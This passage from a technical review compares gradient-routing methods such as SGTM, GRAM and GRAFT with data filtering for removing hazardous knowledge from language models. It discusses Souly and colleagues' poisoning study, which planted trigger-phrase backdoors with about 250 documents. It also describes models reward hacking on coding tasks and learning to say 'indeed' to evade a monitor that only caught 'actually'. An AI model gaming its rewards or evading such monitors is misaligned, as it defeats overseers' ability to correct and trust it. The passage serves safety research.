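SGTM falls between the two filters on medicine, chemistry and environment. The strict filter did badly because it removed those articles. The weak filter kept them, and its model trained on them slightly more than the unfiltered model did, yet still had a 7% penalty, presumably because knowing biology helps a model predict medical text. A perfect filter would also remove the biology inside medical articles, so its penalty would be higher than 7%. Some of SGTM's 38% penalty therefore unavoidably results from not knowing biology, and some is probably due to the reserved parameters absorbing medical knowledge. Separating the two would require labels for individual passages.

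### Ahead at equal loss, behind at the finish

As in the Spanish test, Shilov and colleagues also compared versions of each model saved during training. SGTM had the higher loss on biology at every level of general loss, and also when they compared the models at equal loss on medicine, chemistry and environment.

The weak filter's model came close to SGTM's final general loss after 8,500 of its 9,689 steps, and the strict filter's model did so after 8,000. At those points, both models still predicted biology better than the finished SGTM model did. SGTM is therefore more selective than either filter, and its weaker prediction of biology doesn't come from general undertraining.

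But a developer who filters wouldn't stop training at step 8,500, because the filtered models were still improving. Both finished with a lower general loss than SGTM. Based on the table's penalties, SGTM would need about 16% more compute (1.10 / 0.95) than the weak filter to reach the same general ability. With a fixed compute budget, the developer has to choose between SGTM, which leaves the model with less biology knowledge, and filtering, which gives it more general ability.

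SGTM does worse partly because 3.7% of its training is on biology articles from which its ordinary parameters learn nothing. Ablation then removes whatever general knowledge the reserved parameters learned from unlabelled articles. As in the Spanish test, the first disadvantage would almost disappear for a rare hazard, but the second might remain.

### What the extra loss on biology could mean

Shilov and colleagues expected a method that tolerates label errors to beat even the strict filter, because articles under other labels still contain biology. SGTM did beat the strict filter, even though it trained on every article that filter removed. This result is the study's best evidence that absorption works with a real classifier's errors.

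But some of the extra loss could be damage instead of missing knowledge. Nobody knows what loss a model would have here if it had never seen any biology, because a perfect filter would need correct labels. The stricter filter removed three more fields but raised the biology penalty only from 95% to 96%, so the biology in those fields apparently added little to what the weak filter's model knew. Most of what that model could still predict may be ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which a perfect filter would also leave. A perfect filter might then score 96% or 97%, and SGTM's 99% would include some damage beyond the removal of biology. If biology is instead spread widely through biographies and articles on places, a perfect filter might also reach 99%.

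The team checked whether a few words with extremely low probabilities were raising the average loss. They found instead that many biology tokens had become moderately harder to predict. This rules out the suppression of a few words as the explanation, but not a general weakness in scientific prose, which would also affect many tokens.

The tests give little information about whether a model lost scientific language along with biology. The general test covers culture, geography, history and society, and the related test covers medicine, chemistry and environment. Neither includes physics, mathematics, engineering or computing, where such a model would be likely to do worse. Fine-tuning the models on biology is another way to check whether the knowledge is gone, and a later section covers it.

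### Military history in place of biology

Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the forget set and history, biography and transportation as the related fields. SGTM again had the highest loss on the forget set at any given general loss, and again finished with a higher general loss than the filters. They report these results as curves and do not give compute penalties.

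Military history should be harder to label than biology, because an article about a general is also a biography and an article about a siege is also about a place. Biography is by far the largest topic in Johnson and colleagues' data, covering about 31% of the labeled English articles. If biographies usually outscore other topics, the highest-score rule misses many articles about soldiers, and SGTM's lead suggests that it can handle such overlap. But the repeat used the same classifier and rule as the biology experiment, so it has the same weaknesses.

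### Comparing ways to mask

SGTM is one of several ways to confine flagged text. Shilov and colleagues tried five on the biology task, all with the same reserved part of 64 hidden units and one attention head per layer.

| Variant | What happens on biology articles | Biology loss at equal general loss | General loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | Only reserved parameters change | Highest | Above both filters |
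| Shared outputs | W₂ and W_O change as well | Below both filters | Better than SGTM |
| Shared attention | W₂ and all attention parameters change as well | Below both filters | Better than SGTM |
| Activation-gradient masking | Gradients stop at the ordinary hidden units | About the same as the weak filter | Much worse than the weak filter |
| Activation masking | The ordinary units and heads are off | About the same as the weak filter | Worse than the weak filter |

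The two shared variants did worse than deleting the flagged articles. They have the same reserved parameters as SGTM and train on the same unlabelled text, so absorption should help them too. But in these variants, 137 million tokens of flagged biology also update parameters that ablation does not remove. A developer who loosens the masking to preserve general ability can therefore weaken removal by more than absorption improves it.

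Activation-gradient masking, the approach of Cloud and colleagues, slowed learning far more than any other variant. By the end of training, its losses on both biology and general text were roughly those the weak filter's model had reached 20% of the way through. The problem with activation masking is that it turns off the ordinary parameters, so the reserved ones have to predict biology articles without any of the grammar and vocabulary stored elsewhere.

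These results probably understate what the older method can do, because it is sensitive to its settings and Cloud and colleagues used different settings in their experiments on stories. Shilov and colleagues kept the reserved part the same size for all five variants, which makes the comparison simple, but that size may suit some variants better than others.

### Keeping a version that still knows biology

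A developer might want one training run to produce both a full model for vetted users, such as biosecurity researchers, and an ablated model for everyone else. Filtering needs a second run to produce both.

SGTM's standard configuration doesn't provide it either. Even before ablation, the model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, meaning its biology was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A vetted user would have little reason to want the unablated model. Masking had already reduced the equivalent compute from 100% to 15% by preventing the model from learning biology well, and ablation then reduced it from 15% to 1%.

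The looser configuration described earlier reduced the penalty before ablation to 30%, with only a 3% penalty on the related fields and a 1% gain on general knowledge. After ablation, its biology penalty was 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter. An ordinary model could match the ablated model's biology performance with 12% of the compute, more than twice the 5% needed to match the filtered model. In this experiment, a developer who wanted a useful model for vetted users therefore had to accept an ablated model that knew more biology than the filtered one. Shilov and colleagues call these early findings and tried only three configurations, so a better compromise may exist.

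### The same classifier chose the test

Shilov and colleagues used the classifier's labels both to train the models and to choose the test articles, which limits what the experiment can show about text the classifier missed.

Suppose the classifier labels every article on Madagascar's animals as Africa. Neither filter removes these articles as biology, and SGTM trains on them without masking. The biology test contains none of them, because the same classifier picked its articles. If the models have learned a great deal about lemurs, their biology scores may hardly reflect it. The held-out lemur articles would be in the general-knowledge test, so predicting them well would improve a model's general score. If SGTM absorbed and erased this knowledge, as the developer wants, its general score would get worse.

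The labels miss the same biology for both methods, so the comparison is still fair for the biology that the test covers. But that biology resembles the flagged articles, and according to the absorption argument, SGTM should work best on such material. The results are therefore reasonable evidence about passages on familiar biology inside other articles, such as an account of cell division in an article on cancer. They provide little evidence about kinds of biology that the classifier never flags, where SGTM may do no better than a filter.

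How much biology the classifier missed is also unknown. The Wikimedia Foundation reports that its related classifier has 88% precision and 80% recall against the volunteers' tags. Recall drops to 68% when every topic counts equally, because the classifier does worse on less common topics. These figures don't carry over to the experiment, since they come from a rule that accepts any topic scoring above 0.5.

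The volunteers' tags could provide a partial check. They cover about 96% of English articles and allow several topics per article, so a researcher could collect articles tagged as biology that the highest-score rule put in another category. A clearly higher loss for SGTM than for the filters on those articles would be much stronger evidence that SGTM handles systematic errors.

However, the tags also have gaps, and a classifier trained on them will learn those gaps. In an example from the Wikimedia Foundation, most articles on Nigerian film actors lack the film tag, so the classifier finds fewer articles on Nigerian films than on Hollywood ones. To find similar gaps in biology, people would have to read a sample of articles chosen without the classifier or the tags.

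### Flagging 20 virology words

Cloud and colleagues tested a much narrower set of labels. They trained a 700-million-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, plus about half of a collection of biology texts published with the WMDP test. They flagged only 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine", "DNA", "PCR" and "influenza". In the MLPs of the first eight of the model's 20 layers, those tokens could update only 80 hidden units per layer. The model trained normally on all other text.

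The method's misses are systematic because it never flags the thousands of words in a virology paper that aren't on its list. It also wrongly flags some words because it ignores context, such as "cell" in "cell phone". Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that some problems may need labels that depend on a whole passage.

After training, the team deleted the 80 units in each of the eight layers. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web pages, about 4 million tokens. They then trained it for 20 steps on two of the biology texts to see whether the lost knowledge would return easily, and recorded the lowest loss.

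| Test text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology texts | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Biology texts, without the 20 flagged tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The loss ended up 0.182 higher on the biology texts and 0.032 higher on general text, so the model gave the correct token about 17% less probability than before on biology and about 3% less on general text. Leaving out the 20 flagged tokens barely changed the result, so the effect had spread to words that were never flagged, which absorption would explain.

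In the middle column, ablation alone damaged general text more than biology, so the model must have used the deleted units for much that had nothing to do with viruses. The difference in favour of general text appeared only after the repair, which used only general text. Deleting any 80 units that the model relied on and then training it on web pages might also leave biology slightly worse off, because web pages contain less of it. The tree-story experiment included a control model with the same deletion but no routing. The team reports no such control for virology, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.182 comes from routing.

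They also report no filtered model for comparison. A filter with the same labels would probably achieve little, since it would skip 20 tokens and train on everything around them. That makes gradient routing look promising when labels are this narrow, but the experiment doesn't measure its advantage over filtering. The remaining effect is also small. A developer worried about biological weapons would want a much larger loss on biology than 0.182.

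### How far a narrow label spreads

In their earlier experiment, Cloud and colleagues tied the word "California" to one number in each token's list. That experiment shows more clearly what a narrow label can capture. When they shifted the number in the finished model, four of five sample texts mentioned California, including one about the state's wine industry. None of the five samples from the unaltered model did.

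The number seems to have become associated first with words of the same kind, which appear in similar sentences, and only then with words about the same subject. In the team's list of the 300 closest tokens, "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" are near the top. "Massachusetts" ranks above "Fresno", and "China" ranks above both "Berkeley" and "Yosemite", although Fresno, Berkeley and Yosemite are all in California.

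If hazardous knowledge behaves in the same way, a label on the names of dangerous viruses might spread to the names of harmless viruses before it spreads to the laboratory methods for altering a dangerous one. Ablation would then remove some harmless knowledge and leave some of the hazard. This is only a guess from one word in one model. The list shows which words the number helps to predict, not where the model stores its facts about California. But it suggests that how far a label spreads depends on how similar the model's representations are, which a developer may have little control over.

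A direct test could start with fully labeled virology data and deliberately remove the labels for influenza. An experimenter could then train one model with gradient routing and another with filtering, and measure what each knows about influenza. If gradient routing also removed knowledge of influenza, that would show that absorption can extend to a subject no label covers. In their post on GRAM, Roland and colleagues list label errors that "aren't random and independent from the data" among their open questions. Their test hid half the labels at random, but their virology papers and separate modules would suit this experiment.

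## How much missed text is still learned, and the effect of model size

In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues estimated how much of the missed text an ablated model had learned, a quantity they call leakage. Comparing losses ranks the two methods but doesn't measure this amount. The estimates cover models of four sizes, so they also hint at how SGTM might perform with missing labels in larger models.

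### Leakage

For the measurement, the team first trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. This gave a curve relating the amount of Spanish in training to the loss. The team then found the point on the curve that matched an SGTM model's Spanish loss after ablation, and read off the number of Spanish tokens.

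```
leakage = Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss
          / Spanish tokens that the labels missed
```

When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, the SGTM model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007.

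Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. If a filter misses 144 million Spanish tokens, the model is trained on those tokens and all the English, which makes it the same as the ordinary model at that point on the curve.

The leakage of 965,000 tokens is about 0.13% of all the Spanish tokens, so a filter would need about 99.87% recall to match what SGTM achieved with 80% recall.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the missed share rose to 40%. Even a leakage of 0.02 with 40% missed would correspond to fewer than 6 million of the 287 million missed Spanish tokens. The team repeated the measurement with models of 8, 18 and 34 million parameters. The larger models had lower leakage at every missed share.

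### Problems with the measure

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage without their usual correction for the extremely low probabilities that ablation can cause, to make models of different sizes easier to compare. These low probabilities can raise only the SGTM model's loss, because the ordinary models on the curve were not ablated. The SGTM model may therefore appear to know less Spanish than it does, which would lower the measured leakage.

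Even a small amount of ablation damage could make the measured leakage much lower than the true value. Suppose each tenfold increase in Spanish text lowers an ordinary model's loss by 1. If ablation damage adds 0.3 to the SGTM model's loss, the measured leakage will be half the true value, and if it adds 1, a tenth.

The corrected losses suggest that most of the effect is real, since SGTM's Spanish loss hardly changed until the labels missed more than 20% of the Spanish. But the team gives no corrected leakage figures, so 0.007 is only a rough indication that leakage is low. The SGTM model is worse at English than an ordinary model trained on the same English stories. Some of that weakness probably carries over to Spanish stories, which would also make leakage look too low.

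The embeddings cause an error in the opposite direction. Flagged Spanish stories also update them, and ablation doesn't erase them. Anything the embeddings learn from those stories therefore counts towards the model's remaining Spanish, but the formula divides only by the number of missed tokens. This inflates the leakage estimate most when the labels miss very little.

The embeddings also make the size trend harder to interpret. The two columns of percentages below follow from the published model dimensions.

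| Model | Embeddings, as a share of all parameters | Reserved parameters, as a share of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 83% | 9% |
| 18 million | 72% | 5% |
| 34 million | 57% | 4% |
| 64 million | 40% | 3% |

Training on flagged Spanish can therefore change more than 80% of the smallest model's parameters in ways that ablation doesn't undo, compared with about 40% of the largest model's. This difference, rather than stronger absorption, may explain some of the fall in leakage. If so, the trend would weaken in much larger models, where embeddings usually make up only a few percent of the parameters.

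The last column is more encouraging. The team reserved 64 hidden units and one attention head at every model size, and leakage fell even as the reserved share of each layer shrank. But the stories were equally simple at every size. A larger virology corpus would contain more knowledge and might need more reserved capacity.

### What the gradients reveal about absorption

Low leakage fits the absorption argument but doesn't prove it. Shilov and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the gradients of a trained SGTM model before ablation. They gave it test stories in both languages and computed the gradients without masking. For each group of parameters, they divided the magnitude of the gradient by the magnitude of the parameters. This ratio, the relative gradient norm, measures how strongly a story would change that group.

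Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English stories did, and larger gradients there than in the ordinary parameters. The reserved parameters had therefore become specialised enough to respond to Spanish even without a label. The ordinary parameters were only weakly selective, since Spanish stories produced gradients in them almost as large as English stories did.

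This weak selectivity is hard to reconcile with the low leakage. If unlabelled Spanish produces gradients in the ordinary parameters nearly as large as those from English, we might expect these parameters to learn a fair amount of Spanish. The team acknowledges the discrepancy and suggests that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Ten stories that push a parameter in conflicting directions may leave it roughly where it started, even if their gradient norms are the same as those of ten stories that all push it the same way.

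Dividing by the norm of the parameters may also overstate the importance of the reserved part. Ordinary parameters outnumber reserved ones by about 53 to 1, so if individual parameters are of similar size, the ordinary group's norm is about √53, or 7, times as large. A Spanish story could then produce a relative gradient five times as large in the reserved parameters, yet a larger total gradient in the ordinary ones.

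The model in this test had trained with perfect labels, so its reserved parameters had specialised on all the Spanish text, and its ordinary parameters outside the embeddings had never trained on a Spanish story. The test therefore shows only what would happen if the first missed story arrived at the end of training. In practice, missed stories arrive from the beginning, when the ordinary parameters may still learn some Spanish.

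The test also doesn't check whether the reserved parameters reduce what the ordinary ones learn. An experimenter could check this by measuring the ordinary parameters' gradients on the same Spanish stories with the reserved parameters on and then off. If the absorption argument is right, the gradients should be much smaller when the reserved parameters are on. Repeating the measurement throughout the training of a model whose data has missing labels would show when the protection begins.

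A later study, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found less separation. The team developed GRAFT to stop language models from cheating to get high scores on their training tasks. GRAFT adds two equal sets of parameters to an existing model. An automatic monitor flags some of the cheating, and flagged examples update only one of the sets, which the team erases after training. In exploratory tests on simple tasks, gradient norms did not differ strongly between the two sets, and the team describes its evidence for absorption as weak.

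GRAFT still reduced kinds of cheating that the monitor never flagged. In one task, a 135-million-parameter model earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor could detect "actually" but not "indeed". Penalising flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed". Across six such tasks, penalising or filtering flagged answers left high rates of undetectable cheating, while GRAFT kept both detectable and undetectable cheating low. This is some evidence that gradient routing can handle systematic misses. But a model that already earns the reward through detectable cheating gains less from trying anything else, and this effect is absent when a model trains on a fixed collection of text.

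Ward and colleagues also separate two effects that the absorption argument combines. With inoculation, the removable parameters already predict the missed text well, so that text produces smaller gradients everywhere. With absorption in their narrower sense, a smaller share of each gradient goes to the ordinary parameters. In a test on coding tasks, the team trained the removable parameters on flagged examples alone, froze them, and then trained the ordinary parameters on the remaining data. Frozen parameters can still inoculate, but they can't learn from the missed examples. GRAFT did better than this version, which suggests that the removable parameters need to keep learning. But the team trained only one model with each method, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

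### Filtering and gradient routing in larger models

The leakage measurements stop at 64 million parameters, but three other studies tested larger models. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted how many documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

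| Measurement | Model sizes | Hazard labels | Trend as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM's leakage on Spanish | 8M to 64M | Some hidden at random | Falls |
| Compute slowdown from filtering medicine | 61M to 1.8B | From a real classifier | Rises |
| GRAM's and filtering's compute ratios on removed subjects | 50M to 5B | Complete | Both fall |
| Documents needed to plant a behaviour | 600M to 13B | Not applicable | Roughly constant |

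Filtering had the largest effect in the medical results, where the slowdown at 1.8 billion parameters was more than 7,000× for token filtering and about 30× for document filtering. The amount of training text increases in proportion to model size, as is usual, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 30× slowdown therefore means that the model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters, and a 7,000× slowdown means that it does about as well as one with 21 million.

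The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000× figure seems to require extending the ordinary models' curve below any size that Rathi and Radford trained. The exact number is therefore less certain than the large gap between the two filters. The models' written answers also suggest that token filtering removes more knowledge than document filtering. On common health questions, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers to be about 10 to 20 times less correct than an unfiltered model's, and document filtering reduced correctness less.

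A rising slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less medicine. Suppose the losses on medical text follow these two curves, where C is training compute:

```
ordinary model:  loss = a  × C^(−b)
filtered model:  loss = a' × C^(−b'),   with b' smaller than b

slowdown = (a'/a)^(1/b) × C^(1 − b'/b)
```

If b is 0.1 and b' is 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times as large, but the filtered model's loss on medicine still falls by about 21%. The larger filtered model is better at medicine than the smaller one, though further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. A developer worried about misuse also needs to know the filtered model's absolute capability, because its ability to help an attacker doesn't depend on how much better an unfiltered model would have been.

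Roland and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the trend. Small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general features of language, which filtered text also teaches. Larger models gain more from knowledge specific to each subject, which the filter removes. This would make filtering look more effective with size even if the filter missed nothing, so the trend is weak evidence about the harm from missed text.

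Roland and colleagues' measurements used complete labels. They trained GRAM and filtered models to keep virology but lack cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. At every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was close to filtering's, and both ratios fell as the models grew. The team made only one run per method at 2 billion parameters and above. GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology at 5 billion parameters, which the team attributes to changing how it grouped training batches without correspondingly reducing how often it repeated the technical text.

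GRAM closely matched a perfect filter at every model size, but this doesn't show that it would handle missing labels well at 5 billion parameters. The LoRA method also matched a perfect filter at every size, yet when half the labels were missing, it removed no more than an ordinary filter did, while GRAM removed much more.

### Whether poisoning is a fair comparison

Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. They wanted their models to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text.

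The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, so poisoned text made up 0.00016% of its tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest, but the backdoor worked about as well. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when it planted backdoors during fine-tuning.

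Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models will need increasingly accurate filters. To see why, suppose each document in a corpus has 1,000 tokens, 1% of the documents are hazardous, and a model learns the hazard after training on 250 hazardous documents.

| | 600M parameters | 13B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Hazardous documents | 120,000 | 2.6 million |
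| Recall needed to miss fewer than 250 | 99.8% | 99.99% |

The same reasoning reveals a problem with SGTM. With 80% recall, the labels would miss 520,000 hazardous documents in the larger corpus. A leakage of 0.007 would reduce their effect to that of about 3,500 documents, far fewer than with filtering on the same labels but still well above 250. Leakage would have to be below 0.0005 to stay under that limit, and would have to keep falling if the amount of missed text kept growing.

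However, the figure of 250 documents is unlikely to hold for hazardous knowledge. The poisoned documents all teach the same simple association, and the gibberish they train the model to produce doesn't have to be accurate. No other text uses the trigger, so the clean data never teaches the model a different response to it. Documents about engineering a pathogen each teach different facts, and a model would have to learn many of them correctly and combine them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, so a few missed facts might fade too.

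A model could need fewer examples to learn some facts than to learn a meaningless trigger. If it has already learned a lot of biology, it can connect a new fact about a virus to that material, whereas a meaningless trigger is unrelated to anything it has learned. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model needs five documents or five thousand to learn a hazardous fact.

The Spanish experiment left open whether the share or the absolute amount of missed text matters more. In the poisoning experiments, the absolute amount mattered more for the backdoors tested, so adding harmless text may not dilute the effect of hazardous documents that a filter missed.

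### Why filtering could improve and then get worse

The reversal Rathi and Radford warn of would produce a U-shaped trend, in which a filtered model falls further behind an ordinary one as both grow, then starts to catch up. This could happen even if the filter's recall stays the same. Suppose a model learns a hazardous fact after reading 50 passages that contain it, and a filter catches 99% of passages containing that fact.

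| Amount of training text | Passages with the fact | Ordinary model | Passages the filter misses | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 | Doesn't learn it | 0.1 on average | Doesn't learn it |
| 100× | 1,000 | Learns it | 10 | Doesn't learn it |
| 10,000× | 100,000 | Learns it | 1,000 | Learns it |

Filtering makes no difference in the first row, works in the second and fails in the third. Larger models may also need fewer examples, which would make filtering fail sooner. If SGTM had a leakage of 0.007 here, the 1,000 missed passages would have the same effect as 7, so its model still wouldn't learn the fact. SGTM would also fail with enough missed text, but it would take about 140 times as much as filtering does.

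The calculation assumes that the number of passages about the fact grows in proportion to the corpus. This is plausible for widely discussed science, but a laboratory protocol published in one paper may appear only once, however much text a developer collects. For such a protocol, the risk would rise mainly because larger models learn more from each example.

Rathi and Radford also suggest that capable models could learn a hazardous subject from a few examples in the prompt, for instance from pages found with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with SGTM.

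No experiment has yet found the upturn. Filtering medical text was still becoming more effective at 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond 7 billion. The GRAM series goes up to 5 billion, but its labels were complete, so it couldn't show an upturn caused by missed text.

### The largest comparison with missing labels

The largest model on which anyone has compared SGTM with filtering under imperfect labels is the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. For gradient routing during pretraining more generally, the largest is the 400-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues used to test GRAM with half the labels missing. They tested missing labels only at that size, so their result doesn't show a trend with model size. Anthropic says it hasn't tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models or in a production training pipeline.

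Ward and colleagues made a comparison in a much larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, but they fine-tuned an already trained model and tried to remove a behaviour instead of knowledge. Half of their training examples showed an AI system cheating on a coding task, and they labelled a random 20% of those. The filter deleted the labelled examples, so about 44% of what remained still showed cheating.

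They then tested the models on 99 new tasks. When the prompt didn't tell the models to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the filtered model cheated more often. But a control that updated both sets of parameters on all the data and then erased one set also stayed below about 5%, so this result doesn't show that the labels helped. When the prompt told the models to cheat, the control cheated on about 80% of tasks and the GRAFT model on none.

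A model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated on about 30% of tasks when told to, the same rate as the original Qwen model. GRAFT therefore suppressed a behaviour the model could already produce before this training, rather than preventing it from learning a new one. The comparison used one training run per method and hid labels at random, so it doesn't show how SGTM and filtering would compare in a model of that size that learned hazardous facts from text a real classifier had missed.

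## Whether removed knowledge returns under fine-tuning

Most of the results so far are losses measured soon after training or ablation. A model with a high loss on biology text predicts it badly but may still hold much of the knowledge. Suppose the model's early layers have learned to recognise a virus from its description, and a reserved unit in a late layer uses that signal to raise the score of the virus's name. Ablating the unit raises the loss, but the early layers still recognise the virus, and a little more training could reconnect them to the output.

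Evaluators use a relearning test to look for hidden knowledge of this kind. They fine-tune the model on some forget text and track its loss on other text about the same subject. The loss should fall quickly if the knowledge is only hidden, and more slowly if the model has to learn the subject from the new text. A filtered model is a useful reference because it never trained on the flagged text.

Fine-tuning on a few examples teaches a model little about the subject, so any large improvement probably comes from knowledge the model already had. With millions of tokens, the test mostly measures how much training it takes to teach the subject again. Loss can also fall quickly without removed knowledge returning, because fine-tuning repairs any general damage that ablation did to the model's language ability.

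### Biology in the Wikipedia models

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on equal parts biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. For comparison, they included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model to produce random internal activity on text it should forget and to respond normally to everything else. The last column compares the amount of biology text used in fine-tuning with the 137 million tokens of labelled biology in the original training text.

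| Method | Steps to regain ordinary biology loss | Biology tokens used | Share of the original biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |

The RMU model had learned all the biology before RMU suppressed it, and the knowledge returned quickly under fine-tuning. The SGTM model had also trained on all the biology but needed seven times as many steps to recover it. Ablation must therefore have removed most of what the SGTM model had learned, rather than just hiding it.

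However, the number of steps is a coarse measure for comparing SGTM with the filters. Suppose a filter missed biology equal to 5% of the labelled amount, or about 7 million tokens. Even if the model learned everything in that text, it would need only about 26 fewer steps out of 350. The gap between the weak filter and the other two methods is about that size, so it could reflect missed biology or just as easily be noise.

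The early part of fine-tuning is more informative than the later part about knowledge left in the model. SGTM's biology loss stayed above the strict filter's for the first 150 steps, and then this advantage disappeared.

### Shallow and deep removal

SGTM's final model was worse at general text than either filtered model, which might have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models saved earlier in training, when the models' general loss roughly matched SGTM's. SGTM again had a higher biology loss than the strict filter at first, this time for about 100 steps. It returned to ordinary biology loss in about as many steps as the weak filter did.

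SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than the weak filter's, but the two then converged and stayed together. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM removed some of the biology superficially, leaving it easy to recover, and a substantial part more deeply. The early fall might also come from fine-tuning repairing damage caused by the ablation. Fine-tuning the ablated model on physics or engineering articles first would help separate these explanations, since it should restore the model's ability to predict scientific prose without teaching it much biology.

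Either explanation weakens one of the main results of the Wikipedia experiments. Before fine-tuning, SGTM had a compute penalty of 99% on biology, compared with 95% for the weak filter. If the extra loss came from missing knowledge, SGTM should have stayed behind the weak filter for longer during fine-tuning. Most of its advantage seems to have been shallow, so SGTM may protect no better than the weak filter against someone who can fine-tune the model.

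SGTM matched the weak filter despite training on the biology that the filter deleted, which is good evidence that masking keeps knowledge in flagged text out of the ordinary parameters. There is much weaker evidence that absorption durably removes what the model learns from unflagged text.

### Retraining with some labels missing

Cloud and colleagues tested relearning as label recall fell in their tree-story experiment. At each labelling level, they retrained the models on 64 tree stories and recorded the lowest loss on other tree stories. The original training data contained about 80,000 tree stories, more than a thousand times as many, so the test mainly detects hidden knowledge.

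Whenever some labels were missing, the loss on tree stories after retraining was higher with Expand-Route-Ablate than with filtering, RMU or DEMix. Its advantage over filtering with incomplete labels therefore wasn't just a temporary effect of ablation. The filtered model had already learned about trees from the tree stories that the labels missed, so it had little to relearn. Some of the remaining difference could still come from the broken grammar that Expand-Route-Ablate caused, since retraining on 64 stories may not be enough to repair it.

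When every label was present, the order changed and filtering resisted retraining best, as expected when the filter misses nothing. RMU had raised the loss most before retraining, but retraining undid most of the increase. Expand-Route-Ablate had a higher loss than RMU after retraining, but the two methods were about equal once Cloud and colleagues corrected for Expand-Route-Ablate's generally weaker performance. Applying RMU after Expand-Route-Ablate worked better than either alone.

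Expand-Route-Ablate did no better than RMU with full labels, while SGTM did much better than RMU on Wikipedia. This may be because Expand-Route-Ablate lets flagged text update some layers, and after ablation those layers keep whatever they learned about trees. But the two tests also used very different amounts of text, and neither study ran its relearning test on the other's method.

### GRAM's elicitation test

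Roland and colleagues ran a similar test, which they call elicitation, on GRAM. They fine-tuned each model on a small, fixed sample of text about the removed subject and remeasured its compute ratio. They compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget. On the children's stories, with every label present, the average ratios on removed topics were as follows.

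| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning changed the GRAM and filtered models by almost the same amount, while the MaxEnt model regained nearly all its ability. At 800 million parameters, with virology and the other technical subjects, GRAM again resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt. The fine-tuning sample for each of these subjects was about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the subject's training text.

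These models had complete labels. For the models trained with half the labels hidden, Roland and colleagues discuss the ratios on general text and on the removed subjects, but no elicitation result. GRAM's score of 0.60 against filtering's 0.85 therefore measures what the models could do before fine-tuning, and some of the difference might disappear after it.

GRAM may leave more recoverable knowledge when labels are missing than when they are complete, because unlabelled text updates all the parameters. Tests that varied how often flagged stories updated the ordinary parameters give a reason to check this. Fine-tuning raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.78 when flagged stories never updated those parameters, and from 0.89 to 0.97 when they always did. In the second case, almost all the ability was recoverable even though the topic's module had been on whenever the model trained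 on that topic. Using a specialised module evidently doesn't stop the rest of the network from learning.

Roland and colleagues also found that the removed subjects became harder to elicit as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, for both GRAM and filtering. They used half a million tokens for fine-tuning at every model size. This was about 22% of a subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, so we would expect it to restore less of what the larger model lacked. The results show only that a fixed amount of text achieves less against a larger model, and an attacker who can collect more text might still succeed.

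### Filtering and unlearning as models grow

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning text each model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining under every method, but the share fell fastest for RMU. Filtering's advantage over RMU therefore grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed the following amounts of text, relative to RMU.

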